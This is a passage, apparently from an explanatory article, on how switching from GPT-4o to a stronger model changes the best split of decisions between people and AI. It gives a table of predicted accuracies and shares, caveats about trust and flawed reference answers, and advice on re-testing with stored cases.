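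An organisation does not have to switch models every time the lead changes, but when it does switch, the best way to use people may change as well. To illustrate this, Agarwal and colleagues took 5,000 of their statements and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with access to the web. They used their original curve to predict how people would respond:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
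|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision with the AI's help was slightly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be 3.4 points less accurate with the same people and display, so a designer who relied on the old test would keep a display that now lowers accuracy. Under the best rule, people would still decide about one case in seven, but their contribution to overall accuracy would shrink to a fraction of a point.

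The prediction assumes that people would respond to a probability of 90% from the new model as they did to 90% from the old one. They might trust a better-known model more, or check its answers less carefully. Unreliable reference answers also become a problem as models improve, because they can make overruling the AI look useful when it isn't. The researchers examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

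The designer can first run a new model on a stored set of cases with correct answers and unaided human judgements. This allows the designer to recalculate the model's accuracy, its complementary information value, its overlap with people's evidence and the best division of cases, all without new participants. If any of these has changed much, the designer should test the plain prediction and the new display on people again before relying on either with the new model. The designer should also add new cases to the set regularly, because a model may have seen older ones in training and the patients or applicants may change.
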